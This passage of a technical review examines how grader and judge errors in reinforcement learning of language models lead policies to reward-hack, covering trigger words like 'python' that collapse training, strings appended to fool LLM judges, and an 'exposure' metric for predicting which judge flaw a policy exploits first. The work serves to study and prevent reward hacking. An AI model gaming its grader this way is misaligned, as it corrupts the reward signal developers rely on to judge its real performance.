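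Whether a checker accepts a wrong answer can depend on both the size of the error and the size of the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference. On answers that were off by one, its false-positive rate was 16.0% overall, but 0% for the 1,081 answers with a reference below 10,000 and 100% for the 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more.

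### Finding patterns before training

One way to find such properties is to change a correct answer in a way that can't make it wrong. If a checker accepts an answer but rejects the same answer with a full stop added, the rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to judge the mathematics to know that. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite, including some that deliberately changed the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. One checker, the open-source library math-verify in its default configuration, rejected 37.2% of the rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation, but 0.0% of those that left a fraction unreduced.

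Xin emphasises that whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of this checker's failures on the formats it claims to handle. That share is high partly because half of the test's rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. The checker also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets, so they were just as much of a problem for it as whitespace and punctuation. Which problem matters more in training depends on how often the policy writes each form, which the audit doesn't estimate.

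False positives need a different approach, because an answer can be wrong in endless ways. *Fuzzing* is a software-testing technique in which one program generates many odd inputs to find those that another program mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders for arithmetic, short Python programs and structured requests to software tools. Ray scored every generated output with both a lax grader and a strict one. Outputs that only the lax grader accepts are probable false positives, and sorting them by type shows the pattern.

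Ray deliberately put bugs in the lax graders, such as treating the first number in a response as its answer. These graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong tool requests and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none. The inputs were designed to trigger the bugs, so these rates don't predict how often a policy would trigger them.

A second round gave more useful evidence of a pattern. The fuzzer kept the wrong outputs that the lax graders had accepted and varied them further, and the graders accepted every output in that round. If the errors had been random, these variations would have been accepted no more often than other wrong outputs.

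Ray also repaired the lax graders one check at a time, which shows what causes each group of errors. The arithmetic grader at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. When it required a clearly marked final answer, it accepted 28. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and comparing numbers more strictly removed the remaining 28 errors.

However, the strict grader is only a stand-in for the truth. Ray tried the method on math-verify, which accepted 10 of 60 outputs that the strict standard counted as wrong. Those ten were the only outputs that contained the right number without marking it as the final answer. This is a clear pattern, but it is an error only if the developers require a marked answer. A strict grader can also reject faulty outputs for the wrong reason, as when a tool for checking structured data rejected all 80 faulty requests only because it couldn't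 read any of them. Ray trained no language model, so these tests show that patterns exist but not whether a policy would find them.

Rollouts for the same question tend to share a format, so repeated errors within a group may be another sign of a pattern. The correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), which examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correlation varied widely by answer form, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, which suggests that the checkers consistently mishandle some forms.

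But errors can cluster within groups even when they are random, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each wrong one. Suppose also that the policy always gets half of the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. The grader then errs on none of the rollouts for the first half and on 50% of those for the second. The within-group correlation is the variance of this error rate across questions, 0.0625, divided by the total variance of the errors, 0.1875, which gives 0.33, all of it due to differences in difficulty.

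Xin acknowledges this but doesn't try to separate the effect of difficulty. The paper also doesn't make clear how it distinguished a checker's errors from the policy's wrong answers when computing the correlation. It used the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, but not the human labels Xin collected for another part of the study. If it counted the policy's wrong answers as checker errors, the correlation would mostly measure how consistently the policy fails.

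The remedy is to calculate the correlation separately for right and wrong outputs. In the coin-toss example, the correlation among wrong outputs is zero. If some correlation remains in real data, the error rate depends on the question or on something the rollouts share, so the errors are systematic.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested what such patterns do to a policy by building them into a grader that was otherwise exact. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each step used four rollouts on each of 64 questions, and no question was repeated. They tested each trained model on 500 new questions, sampling 16 answers to each. The table shows *pass@1*, the percentage of answers that were correct.

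| Error built into the grader | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Refuses 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers that use a certain formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
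| Refuses right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the true one | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the training curves by how the oracle reward changes. In a *delay*, the reward rises more slowly than with an exact grader but ends at a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then levels off too low. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls. They classify the random errors and the format-based refusals as delays, the near misses and "Certainly" as plateaus, and "python" as a collapse.

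Randomly accepting half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting near misses lowered it by 16 to 19. A grader's initial error rate does not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues point out that a grader can cause collapse even if its false-positive rate is very low at the start. Such a grader has a J close to 1, whereas the grader that randomly accepted half of all wrong answers had a J of 0.5 and did far less damage.

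A model that plateaus also keeps more of its ability than one that collapses. With 16 attempts at each question, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0% of the questions at least once, compared with 91.0% after training with an exact grader. It could still do the sums, but less reliably. The "python" model solved only 4.0%. Some of the improvement before a plateau may come from less varied answers. Egashira and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3% just by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the outputs are, from 1 to 0.6.

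False negatives that follow a pattern can do less harm than random ones. When the grader rejected correct answers containing the formula marker, the models stopped using the marker, which ended the errors. OLMo finished at 93.0%, almost as high as with an exact grader. When the grader instead rejected half of OLMo's correct answers at random, the model had no way to avoid the errors and finished at 80.0%. Adopting the marker was harder for OLMo than dropping it, but it still reached 84.6% when it had to adopt the marker to avoid rejection.

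The 80.0% is also evidence against the claim that random noise only delays learning. It is 13.5 points below the result with an exact grader, although Egashira and colleagues conclude that moderate random noise doesn't significantly affect final performance. The learning rate shrank during training, which made it hard for a slow run to catch up near the end. Without a longer run, we can't tell whether the noise only delayed OLMo's learning or lowered the level it could reach.

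The rescaling formula for random errors predicts that false negatives do more harm than false positives when accuracy is above 50%. OLMo fits this prediction, with 80.0% under random false negatives and 87.4% under random false positives at the same rate. Qwen doesn't, with 84.1% and 82.2%, though that gap is small.

In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance for near misses by accepting only those above the true answer, or only those below it. This one-sided grader made strictly fewer errors at the start than the two-sided one, but it harmed the models more, especially OLMo. Both graders' false-positive rates rose to nearly 1, so the final rate doesn't explain the difference. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided grader teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

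For example, suppose the true answer is 100 and the policy's answers land anywhere within 5 of the number it aims for. If the grader accepts everything from 90 to 110, aiming at 100 always succeeds, so training doesn't push the policy to aim elsewhere. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, half of the answers aimed at 100 fail. Aiming at 105 always succeeds, so training pushes the policy away from the true answer.

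The main results held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms, and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model trained for 250 steps. With one of those algorithms, Dr. GRPO, the near-miss plateau began to decline slightly after about step 200, so a plateau may not be stable. Results also depended on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the grader were exact. The same model collapsed under most near-miss tolerances, whereas the base models had only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding those did little to improve it.

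These results all come from one arithmetic task with errors introduced by hand. A grader whose errors arise naturally may combine several patterns, some of which will depend on the questions.

### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang studied errors of that kind. They started with mathematics problems from earlier research, in which the answer keys were supposedly wrong answers produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In that research, the same model trained on these keys came within 5% of a model trained on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked the keys with stronger language models and by hand, and removed 16.4% of them because the answers were actually acceptable. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had missed an equivalent form.

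That left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of these and problems with correct keys. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys grew, and they found no share small enough to be harmless. The average loss was 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points with 100%.

The model received 149% more reward with the wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys matched answers it already tended to give. J is therefore negative on these questions, and training makes the model's usual mistakes more likely while the reward curve looks excellent.

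Under the theory for random errors, a negative J on every question should lead to collapse. But the model did about as well as one that Zhu and Kang rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and it still beat the untrained model on single attempts. The damage was clearer with several attempts per problem, where its solve rate was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's. A likely reason for the limited damage is that a wrong key rewards a wrong answer to only one question, whereas a trigger such as "python" earns a reward on every question, so the habit of using it carries over to new ones.

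Zhu and Kang also replaced the answer keys with random integers, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. The keys were chosen at random, but each stays the same every time the model returns to the question, so repetition doesn't cancel the errors as it does when grades are flipped at random each time.

This also explains why methods for random noise may fail here. Zhu and Kang tested five alternatives to GRPO with half of the keys wrong, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct keys. One of the five was the correction by Cai and colleagues, which assumes that errors are random. Zhu and Kang supplied it with the true error rates, but the errors in their test depended on the question.

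Human annotators' mistakes may differ from a model's own. Zhu and Kang checked 600 problems from BIRD, a collection of plain-language questions for models to turn into database queries, and corrected by hand the 372 (62%) that had errors. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original problems than on the corrected ones. This difference reflects the combined effect of all the annotation errors, since the corrections removed them all at once. Finding out how much the errors' pattern contributed would require training on the same number of errors spread at random.

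## Measuring how much reward an error is worth

If a grader wrongly adds 0.05 to one answer's reward while other answers to the same question receive 0 or 1, the error is small. If all the others receive exactly zero, the same 0.05 gives that answer the highest reward in its group. We therefore have to compare the size of an error with the spread of rewards in the group.

### An undeserved bonus in a group of eight

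Suppose a grader gives one wrong answer a bonus $b$ and gives the other seven rollouts nothing. The mean reward is $b/8$ and the standard deviation is $b\sqrt{7}/8$, so under GRPO the rollout with the bonus has the advantage

$$A = \frac{b - b/8}{b\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

The size of the bonus cancels, as it did in the earlier example of grader (d). (The figure of 2.47 given there comes from the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight.)

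If one of the other seven rollouts is right and earns 1, the mean rises to 0.131 and the standard deviation to 0.329. The rollout with the 0.05 bonus is now below the mean, and its advantage is about −0.25. The right answer gets +2.64 and the six remaining wrong answers get −0.40 each. Training discourages the rollout with the bonus, though less than it discourages the other wrong answers.

An answer has a positive advantage when its reward exceeds the average reward of the other seven. If $k$ of those seven are right and earn 1 each, and the rest earn nothing, the bonus has to exceed $k/7$. That threshold is about 0.14 when one is right and 0.57 when four are.

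Small errors can also matter on questions the policy has already mastered. If all eight answers are right and the bonus raises the reward for one of them from 1 to 1.05, that answer's advantage is again 2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in general, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

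For pass/fail rewards in a group of eight, this effect is modest. The standard deviation is 0.33 when the group splits 7–1, compared with 0.5 for an even split, although *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, calls the 7–1 figure "tiny". If one member of the group gets a bonus of 0.05 and the rewards are otherwise equal, the standard deviation is 0.017, a thirtieth of the even split's.

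GRPO's division by the standard deviation affects pass/fail rewards more in larger groups. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, in large groups, GRPO in effect raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the pass rate $p$. The slope of that function is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and about 10 at 1%. If the only passes on a hard question are grading errors, and they make up 1% of outputs, the division multiplies GRPO's push toward them by about five, relative to its push on a question with a 50% pass rate.

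### What changes without the division

Dr. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues proposed as a repair, subtracts the group mean and stops there.

| Group of eight | Advantage of the rollout with the bonus, GRPO | Same, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1, seven others earn 0 | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| Bonus of 0.05, seven others earn 0 | +2.65 | +0.044 |
| Bonus of 0.05 added to one of eight right answers | +2.65 | +0.044 |
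| Bonus of 0.05, one other earns 1, six earn 0 | −0.25 | −0.081 |

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the division by the group's standard deviation shrinks the advantage of a lone success by a factor of about 3 in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128. If the rewards in a group of eight differ only by a 0.05 bonus for one response, the factor is about 60.

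But the signs in the table stay the same. If the policy keeps earning a small bonus on questions where nothing else earns reward, Dr. GRPO still makes the rewarded behaviour more common, but more slowly. The same is true of leave-one-out training, which compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that leave-one-out advantages equal those of Dr. GRPO times a constant, which is 8/7 in a group of eight.

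Discarding groups in which all rewards are equal, as DAPO does, doesn't help either if the filter compares the rewards themselves. Even a very small bonus makes one reward differ from the others, so the group is kept.

### Pricing an error by inserting its trigger

To find out how much an error pays, an investigator can take outputs that the policy has produced, insert the suspected trigger, and have the grader score both versions. If $y'$ is the output $y$ with the trigger added, the price is

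$$\Delta = r(x,y') - r(x,y)$$

If the trigger doesn't affect whether the answer is right, the oracle reward is the same for both versions, so any difference in score is due to the error. To measure how much reward the policy currently gets from the trigger, the investigator can also remove it from outputs that already contain it.

Of the earlier graders, (c) added 1 to wrong answers containing a certain phrase, and (d) added 0.05. When 40% of answers are wrong, including the phrase raises reward by an average of 0.40 under (c) and 0.02 under (d). Both gains are larger on hard questions and shrink as the policy improves, so it is better to record them separately for each level of difficulty than to report one average.

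The average reward a trigger adds can also hide how much that reward varies between outputs. A trigger that always adds 0.05 has the same average as one that adds 1 to a twentieth of outputs and nothing to the rest. In a group with one right answer, a wrong answer with the first trigger gets a negative advantage, while one with the second occasionally gets the same advantage as the right answer. If the grader is a model whose scores vary from one reading to the next, the investigator should also score some unchanged outputs twice to see how large a difference arises by chance.

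For a pass/fail judge, the reward from an error can be measured as the change in the acceptance rate. Gupta and Joshi report tests in which researchers appended short strings to wrong answers. Strings found by searching a judge's own output distribution raised its false-positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. With more realistic strings, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma. The rates for the searched strings are an upper bound on what a policy might gain, because a policy in training doesn't search for the best string in this way.

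Gupta and Joshi also describe a test that resembles removal. Researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and then rephrased the policy's outputs. About 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. That share came from the wording as a whole, and the test doesn't identify which features of it the model rewarded.

These tests depend on changing one thing at a time, which is easy for a fixed phrase and hard for something like a confident tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that nobody can produce a version of a text that differs only in one such attribute, and uses rewrites by a language model as approximations. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring how an attribute affects a reward model, checks such rewrites by using a second rewrite to change the attribute back. The scores did not return to their original distribution,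 so the rewriter must also have altered other features. Comparing the first rewrite with the second is therefore safer than comparing it with the original, because both have been through the rewriter and many of its side effects cancel.

Insertion can mislead even when the edit is perfect, because a policy may behave differently in other ways when it writes the trigger itself. With the "python" grader of Egashira and colleagues, inserting the word into a finished answer leaves the arithmetic unchanged, but the policy that learned to write the word stopped doing the arithmetic properly. The insertion test would have correctly measured how much reward the word earns but missed the decline in the arithmetic. An investigator can check for this by making the policy begin its output with the trigger and then continue. The difference between that score and the score after a plain insertion comes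 from the behaviour that accompanies the trigger.

### Does a larger error spread faster?

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied the size of an error directly. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on open-ended tasks, using two copies of a larger model as judges. One judge scored each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The other returned 1 if the response had a particular feature and 0 if it did not. The policy's reward was the first score plus $\alpha$ times the second, so $\alpha$ is the size of the error.

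The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.5, and features took hold after 68 to 478 steps. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with $\alpha$ at 0.3 and 1.0. In one, on medical questions from HealthBench, the second judge rewarded certain closing phrases, such as "feel free" to ask more. In the other, on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct, it rewarded a rigid response format. The table shows the steps at which the feature reached various levels of prevalence, and the *onset*, explained below.

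| Feature | $\alpha$ | Onset | 20% prevalence | Later level | Steps between levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing phrase | 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 (60%) | 29 |
| Closing phrase | 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 (60%) | 18 |
| Closing phrase | 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 (60%) | 20 |
| Format | 0.3 | 316 | 171 | 311 (30%) | 140 |
| Format | 0.5 | 301 | 171 | 311 (30%) | 140 |
| Format | 1.0 | 262 | 169 | 312 (30%) | 143 |

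Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger error speeds up discovery but hardly changes how fast the behaviour spreads afterwards. They attribute that speed to how hard the behaviour is to produce. When they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the rewarded words every time but the format only 66% of the time.

The onset figures partly depend on how Wang and colleagues define onset. The average reward from the bonus must reach a fixed level between 0.08 and 0.12, and the behaviour must reach a minimum prevalence. If the sweep kept those levels, a third of outputs must earn the bonus for the average to reach 0.10 when $\alpha$ is 0.3, but only a tenth when $\alpha$ is 1.0. A larger error would then have an earlier onset even if the behaviour spread at the same rate. This could account for the whole change in onset for the format, which reached 20% prevalence at almost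 the same step in all three runs. But for the closing phrase, that step fell from 139 to 80, so the larger error did help the policy find it sooner.

The prevalence figures may have a similar problem. In the main analysis, prevalence is the share of outputs scoring at least 0.99 that have the feature. When $\alpha$ is 1.0, every output that earns the bonus scores that high, whatever its quality, but when $\alpha$ is 0.3, it also needs 0.69 from the rubric. If the sweep used the same rule, the rows aren't fully comparable.

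Normalisation offers another explanation for the closing phrase. Suppose a share $f$ of a large group has the feature, and the rubric scores have a standard deviation $s$ and don't depend on the feature. Under GRPO, the average advantage of outputs with the feature then exceeds that of outputs without it by

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s^2 + \alpha^2 f(1-f)}}$$

While the feature is rare, $s$ dominates the denominator, so the gap is nearly proportional to $\alpha$. Once the feature is common, the bonus creates much of the variation in reward, so a larger $\alpha$ increases both the numerator and the denominator. If $s$ is 0.25, raising $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1.0 makes the gap 3.1 times as large at a prevalence of 1%, but only 1.9 times as large at 25%. Normalisation should therefore make the size of an error matter more when a policy is discovering the feature than when the feature is spreading,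 as happened with the closing phrase.

The formula explains the format less well, because size made no difference for the format even early on, and the formula predicts that only if the rubric scores within a group were nearly identical. With $s$ at 0.05, the gap at 25% prevalence grows by just 6%. The difficulty of producing the format is a more natural explanation, though both factors may have contributed. Repeating the sweep with Dr. GRPO would help separate them, because the gap would then be exactly $\alpha$ at every prevalence.

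The smallest error in the sweep, 0.3, is nearly a third of the rubric score's range, so the results provide little evidence about errors of 0.05. The table also appears to be based on one run per setting.

### Rare errors that are very large

Normalisation also limits the influence of a very large error. In a group of eight, no rollout can have an advantage above $\sqrt{7}$, so a mistaken reward of 1,000 gets the same 2.65 as a lone bonus of 0.05. However, the mistaken reward nearly erases the differences among the other seven rollouts, where the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by only 0.003. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes training less sensitive to small errors, but it would give the mistaken reward an advantage of 875, and only safeguards such as clipping would limit the damage.

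Most pass/fail graders can't give a reward of 1,000, but rare errors can do great harm even when rewards stay between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves this for an agent that moves among a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward and an observed one, and the error is a fixed function of the state and its true reward. The paper measures *regret*, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy would.

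If the errors are unrestricted, no agent can do well in the worst case, because any observed rewards are compatible with opposite true rewards. Everitt and colleagues therefore make assumptions that favour the agent. The number of corrupt states has a fixed upper limit, and some states may be known to be safe. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them. High true rewards are common among the states not known to be safe. At most a tenth of these states have a true reward below 0.1, at most half have one below 0.5, and so on.

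Two corrupt states are still enough for near-maximal regret. Suppose there are 100 states, none known to be safe, with observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The true rewards are the same except that the highest and lowest are swapped. The agent explores, finds the state with an observed reward of 1, and stays there, receiving a true reward of 0.01. Its regret is 0.99 per step. The errors affect 2% of the states and average zero, but that doesn't help an agent that always chooses the state with the highest observed reward.

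The result also covers an agent that tries to maximise the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence. This agent has no interest in corrupted rewards for their own sake, but it can't tell which states are corrupt. (For this agent, the proof also needs the prior beliefs to favour one state over all others after exploration, which nearly all priors do.)

This is a worst-case theorem, so it shows that such environments exist, not that they are typical. The agent also visits every state before settling on one, whereas a language model samples only a tiny fraction of possible outputs. Much of the loss comes from always choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent choosing at random among all states above a suitable reward threshold has a regret of at most about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt. With the 2% in the example,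 their formula gives a limit of 0.26.

### When a KL penalty fails to contain large errors

Reward models trained on human preferences often have no upper limit on their scores, and developers commonly rely on a KL penalty to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model misjudges. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, shows that this protection depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any decaying exponential, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

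The first theorem assumes only that the starting distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. There is then another distribution with as high a mean as we like and as small a KL divergence from the first as we like. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $1/t$. These rewards now contribute at least 1 to the mean. If the original probability of exceeding $t$ was $q$, the KL divergence is roughly

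$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{q}$$

With a heavy tail such as $q = t^{-3}$, this is about 0.014 at $t = 1{,}000$ and keeps shrinking as $t$ grows. With a light tail such as $q = e^{-t}$, it is about 0.99 at the same threshold and approaches 1. Replacing $1/t$ with $c/t$ raises the mean by about $c$ instead, and this value still shrinks to zero under a heavy tail.

A further theorem applies this to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text and that the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Some policy then gets an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. If true quality is light-tailed, average quality is no better than at the start as the KL divergence approaches zero. Both theorems allow the error to depend on quality. But they prove only that such policies exist, and according to the paper, whether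 training reaches one depends on the training dynamics.

The reassuring theorem about light tails needs stronger assumptions. Error and quality must be independent and both light-tailed, quality must have no upper limit, and the total reward must have a continuous distribution. If these hold, the average quality of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

Even light-tailed error can stop quality from improving if it is not independent of quality. In a counterexample from the paper, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but its standard deviation is 2 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The highest scores therefore come almost entirely from outputs of middling quality, because only those have large errors. The paper states that average quality approaches 0 as selection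 favors ever higher scores. The limit should be 1, because the best of those middling outputs need the smallest error to reach a given score, but in either case quality stops improving.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They searched for token sequences that one of the models scored unusually highly. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would increase its KL divergence by more than 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. They didn't search every sequence, so more extreme rewards may exist.

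An error that is independent of quality can still be a fixed function of the output, and a policy can learn it. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 whenever an answer ends with a certain word, and the starting policy uses that word in 1% of its good answers and 1% of its bad ones. The error is then independent of quality. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, which here splits into one factor for quality and another for the word. Quality improves just as it would under a perfect grader, but the odds of using the word are also multiplied by $e^{0.05/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the word goes from 1% of answers to 11%. If the bonus were 0.3, it would appear in more than 99.9%.

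## Testing whether the policy can learn the pattern

A policy may never learn to exploit a grader's error, even if the error follows a clear pattern and adds a lot of reward. That depends on whether the policy ever triggers the error, whether the reward strengthens the behaviour that triggered it, and whether the policy can then trigger it reliably. An investigator can test all three conditions at least roughly, and can do most of this testing before training.

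### Does the policy ever produce the trigger?

A policy learns only from the outputs it samples. Egashira and colleagues' runs sampled 128,000 outputs each. At that size, a behaviour with a probability of one in a million would appear 0.13 times per run on average, so about seven in eight runs would never contain it. One with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about 128 times.

Similarly, a grader flaw that made two base models collapse did not harm the instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python". The danger of the flaw depended on both the policy and the grader.

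An investigator can estimate how often a policy produces a trigger by sampling outputs from the starting policy and counting those that contain it. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 outputs for each combination of policy and problem set. If a pattern doesn't appear in 4,000 outputs, its probability is below about 0.075% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run with 256 rollouts a step would initially produce the pattern less than once every five steps on average.

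This limit applies to the starting probability, which may change. A phrase can become more common because it tends to accompany correct answers. Training can also move the policy toward the trigger in stages if an error gives more reward to outputs closer to it.

### Predicting which flaw a policy exploits first

Lyu and colleagues combined the policy's habits and the judge's weaknesses into one number, which they call *exposure*:

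$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of rollouts in a step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that show a pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of rewarded outputs with the pattern per step when training starts. With 256 rollouts, a pattern that appears in 2% of outputs and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

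They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with a judge model as the only grader. They tracked the 14 kinds of degenerate answer mentioned earlier, such as a bare claim to be correct. The untrained policy produced these so rarely that exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every one.

Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the patterns. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made each pattern 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples and rotated these rates across three starting policies, so a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges.

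The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three control runs without planted patterns. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test outputs that showed it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how well each measurement predicted exploitation. The last column gives the *AUROC* for the 24 runs with the four main judges, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one.

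| Measured before training | Runs where the top-ranked pattern was the first exploit | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate has a high AUROC partly because the judges never accepted many of the patterns, and those are easy to rule out. It is much worse for identifying the first exploit among the patterns that do fool the judge.

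A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would learn to exploit it. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge with a version of it that developers had fine-tuned, using the same starting policies for both. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted some of the degenerate patterns far more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

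The 12 runs with exploitation began from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Ten more runs provide better evidence, because Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In six of these runs, they planted just two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure and one of its two components predicted different first exploits. The policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure in all six. In the other four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three. The wrong prediction involved the pattern mentioned earlier, which the judge accepted only slightly more often than it accepted the policy's outputs in general.

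Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, it began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure, or about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 70 for an exposure of 4. By then, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for the pattern. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began earlier, at 62% to 73% of the step this formula predicts, but still inside the 90% window that Lyu and colleagues had recorded.

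High exposure didn't always lead to exploitation, which occurred only on hard problems. On easy ones, the policy never learned to exploit even a pattern with an exposure of 9.4. The judges that were easier to fool accepted more than 60% of all outputs on the easy problems, so a pattern that fooled them half the time scored below average there. Lyu and colleagues tried a version of the formula that subtracts the judge's overall acceptance rate from its acceptance rate for the pattern. This raised the AUROC to 0.993, but it was a secondary analysis, not one of their five main tests.

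Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because it describes the starting policy. In six runs a second pattern took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, it sets the group's average, so only something that earns more can score above that average.

These results come from one small policy and a list of patterns that other researchers had published. Exposure can rank the flaws on a list, but it can't find flaws that are missing from it.

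### Does the reward strengthen the behaviour behind the trigger?

Training changes the probability of whole outputs, so a reward for a word also strengthens whatever else the policy does when it writes that word. Egashira and colleagues measure whether that behaviour goes with success at the task. If $S_t$ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger $t$, its *conditional advantage* is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

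where $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that output $y_i$ would have under an error-free grader. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be better than others for the same question. The scale takes some getting used to. If every question had a pass rate of 20%, a conditional advantage of 0.27 would mean that outputs with the trigger were right about 31% of the time, and a value of −0.13 would mean about 15%.

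To test whether this number predicts the outcome of training, Egashira and colleagues needed many triggers. They sampled 10,240 outputs from a base model, 16 for each of 640 questions, and listed the three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. Of these 510 phrases, 149 consisted only of letters, 30 with a positive conditional advantage and 119 with a negative one. They then trained one policy for each of the 30 and for a random quarter of the 119, each time with a grader that accepted any output containing the phrase. The runs lasted up to 300 steps, although 18 reached a four-hour time limit first. Four of the phrases illustrate the results:

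| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 | To use the phrase while doing the sums |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 | To describe each addition with the phrase |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | To do the sums without the phrase |
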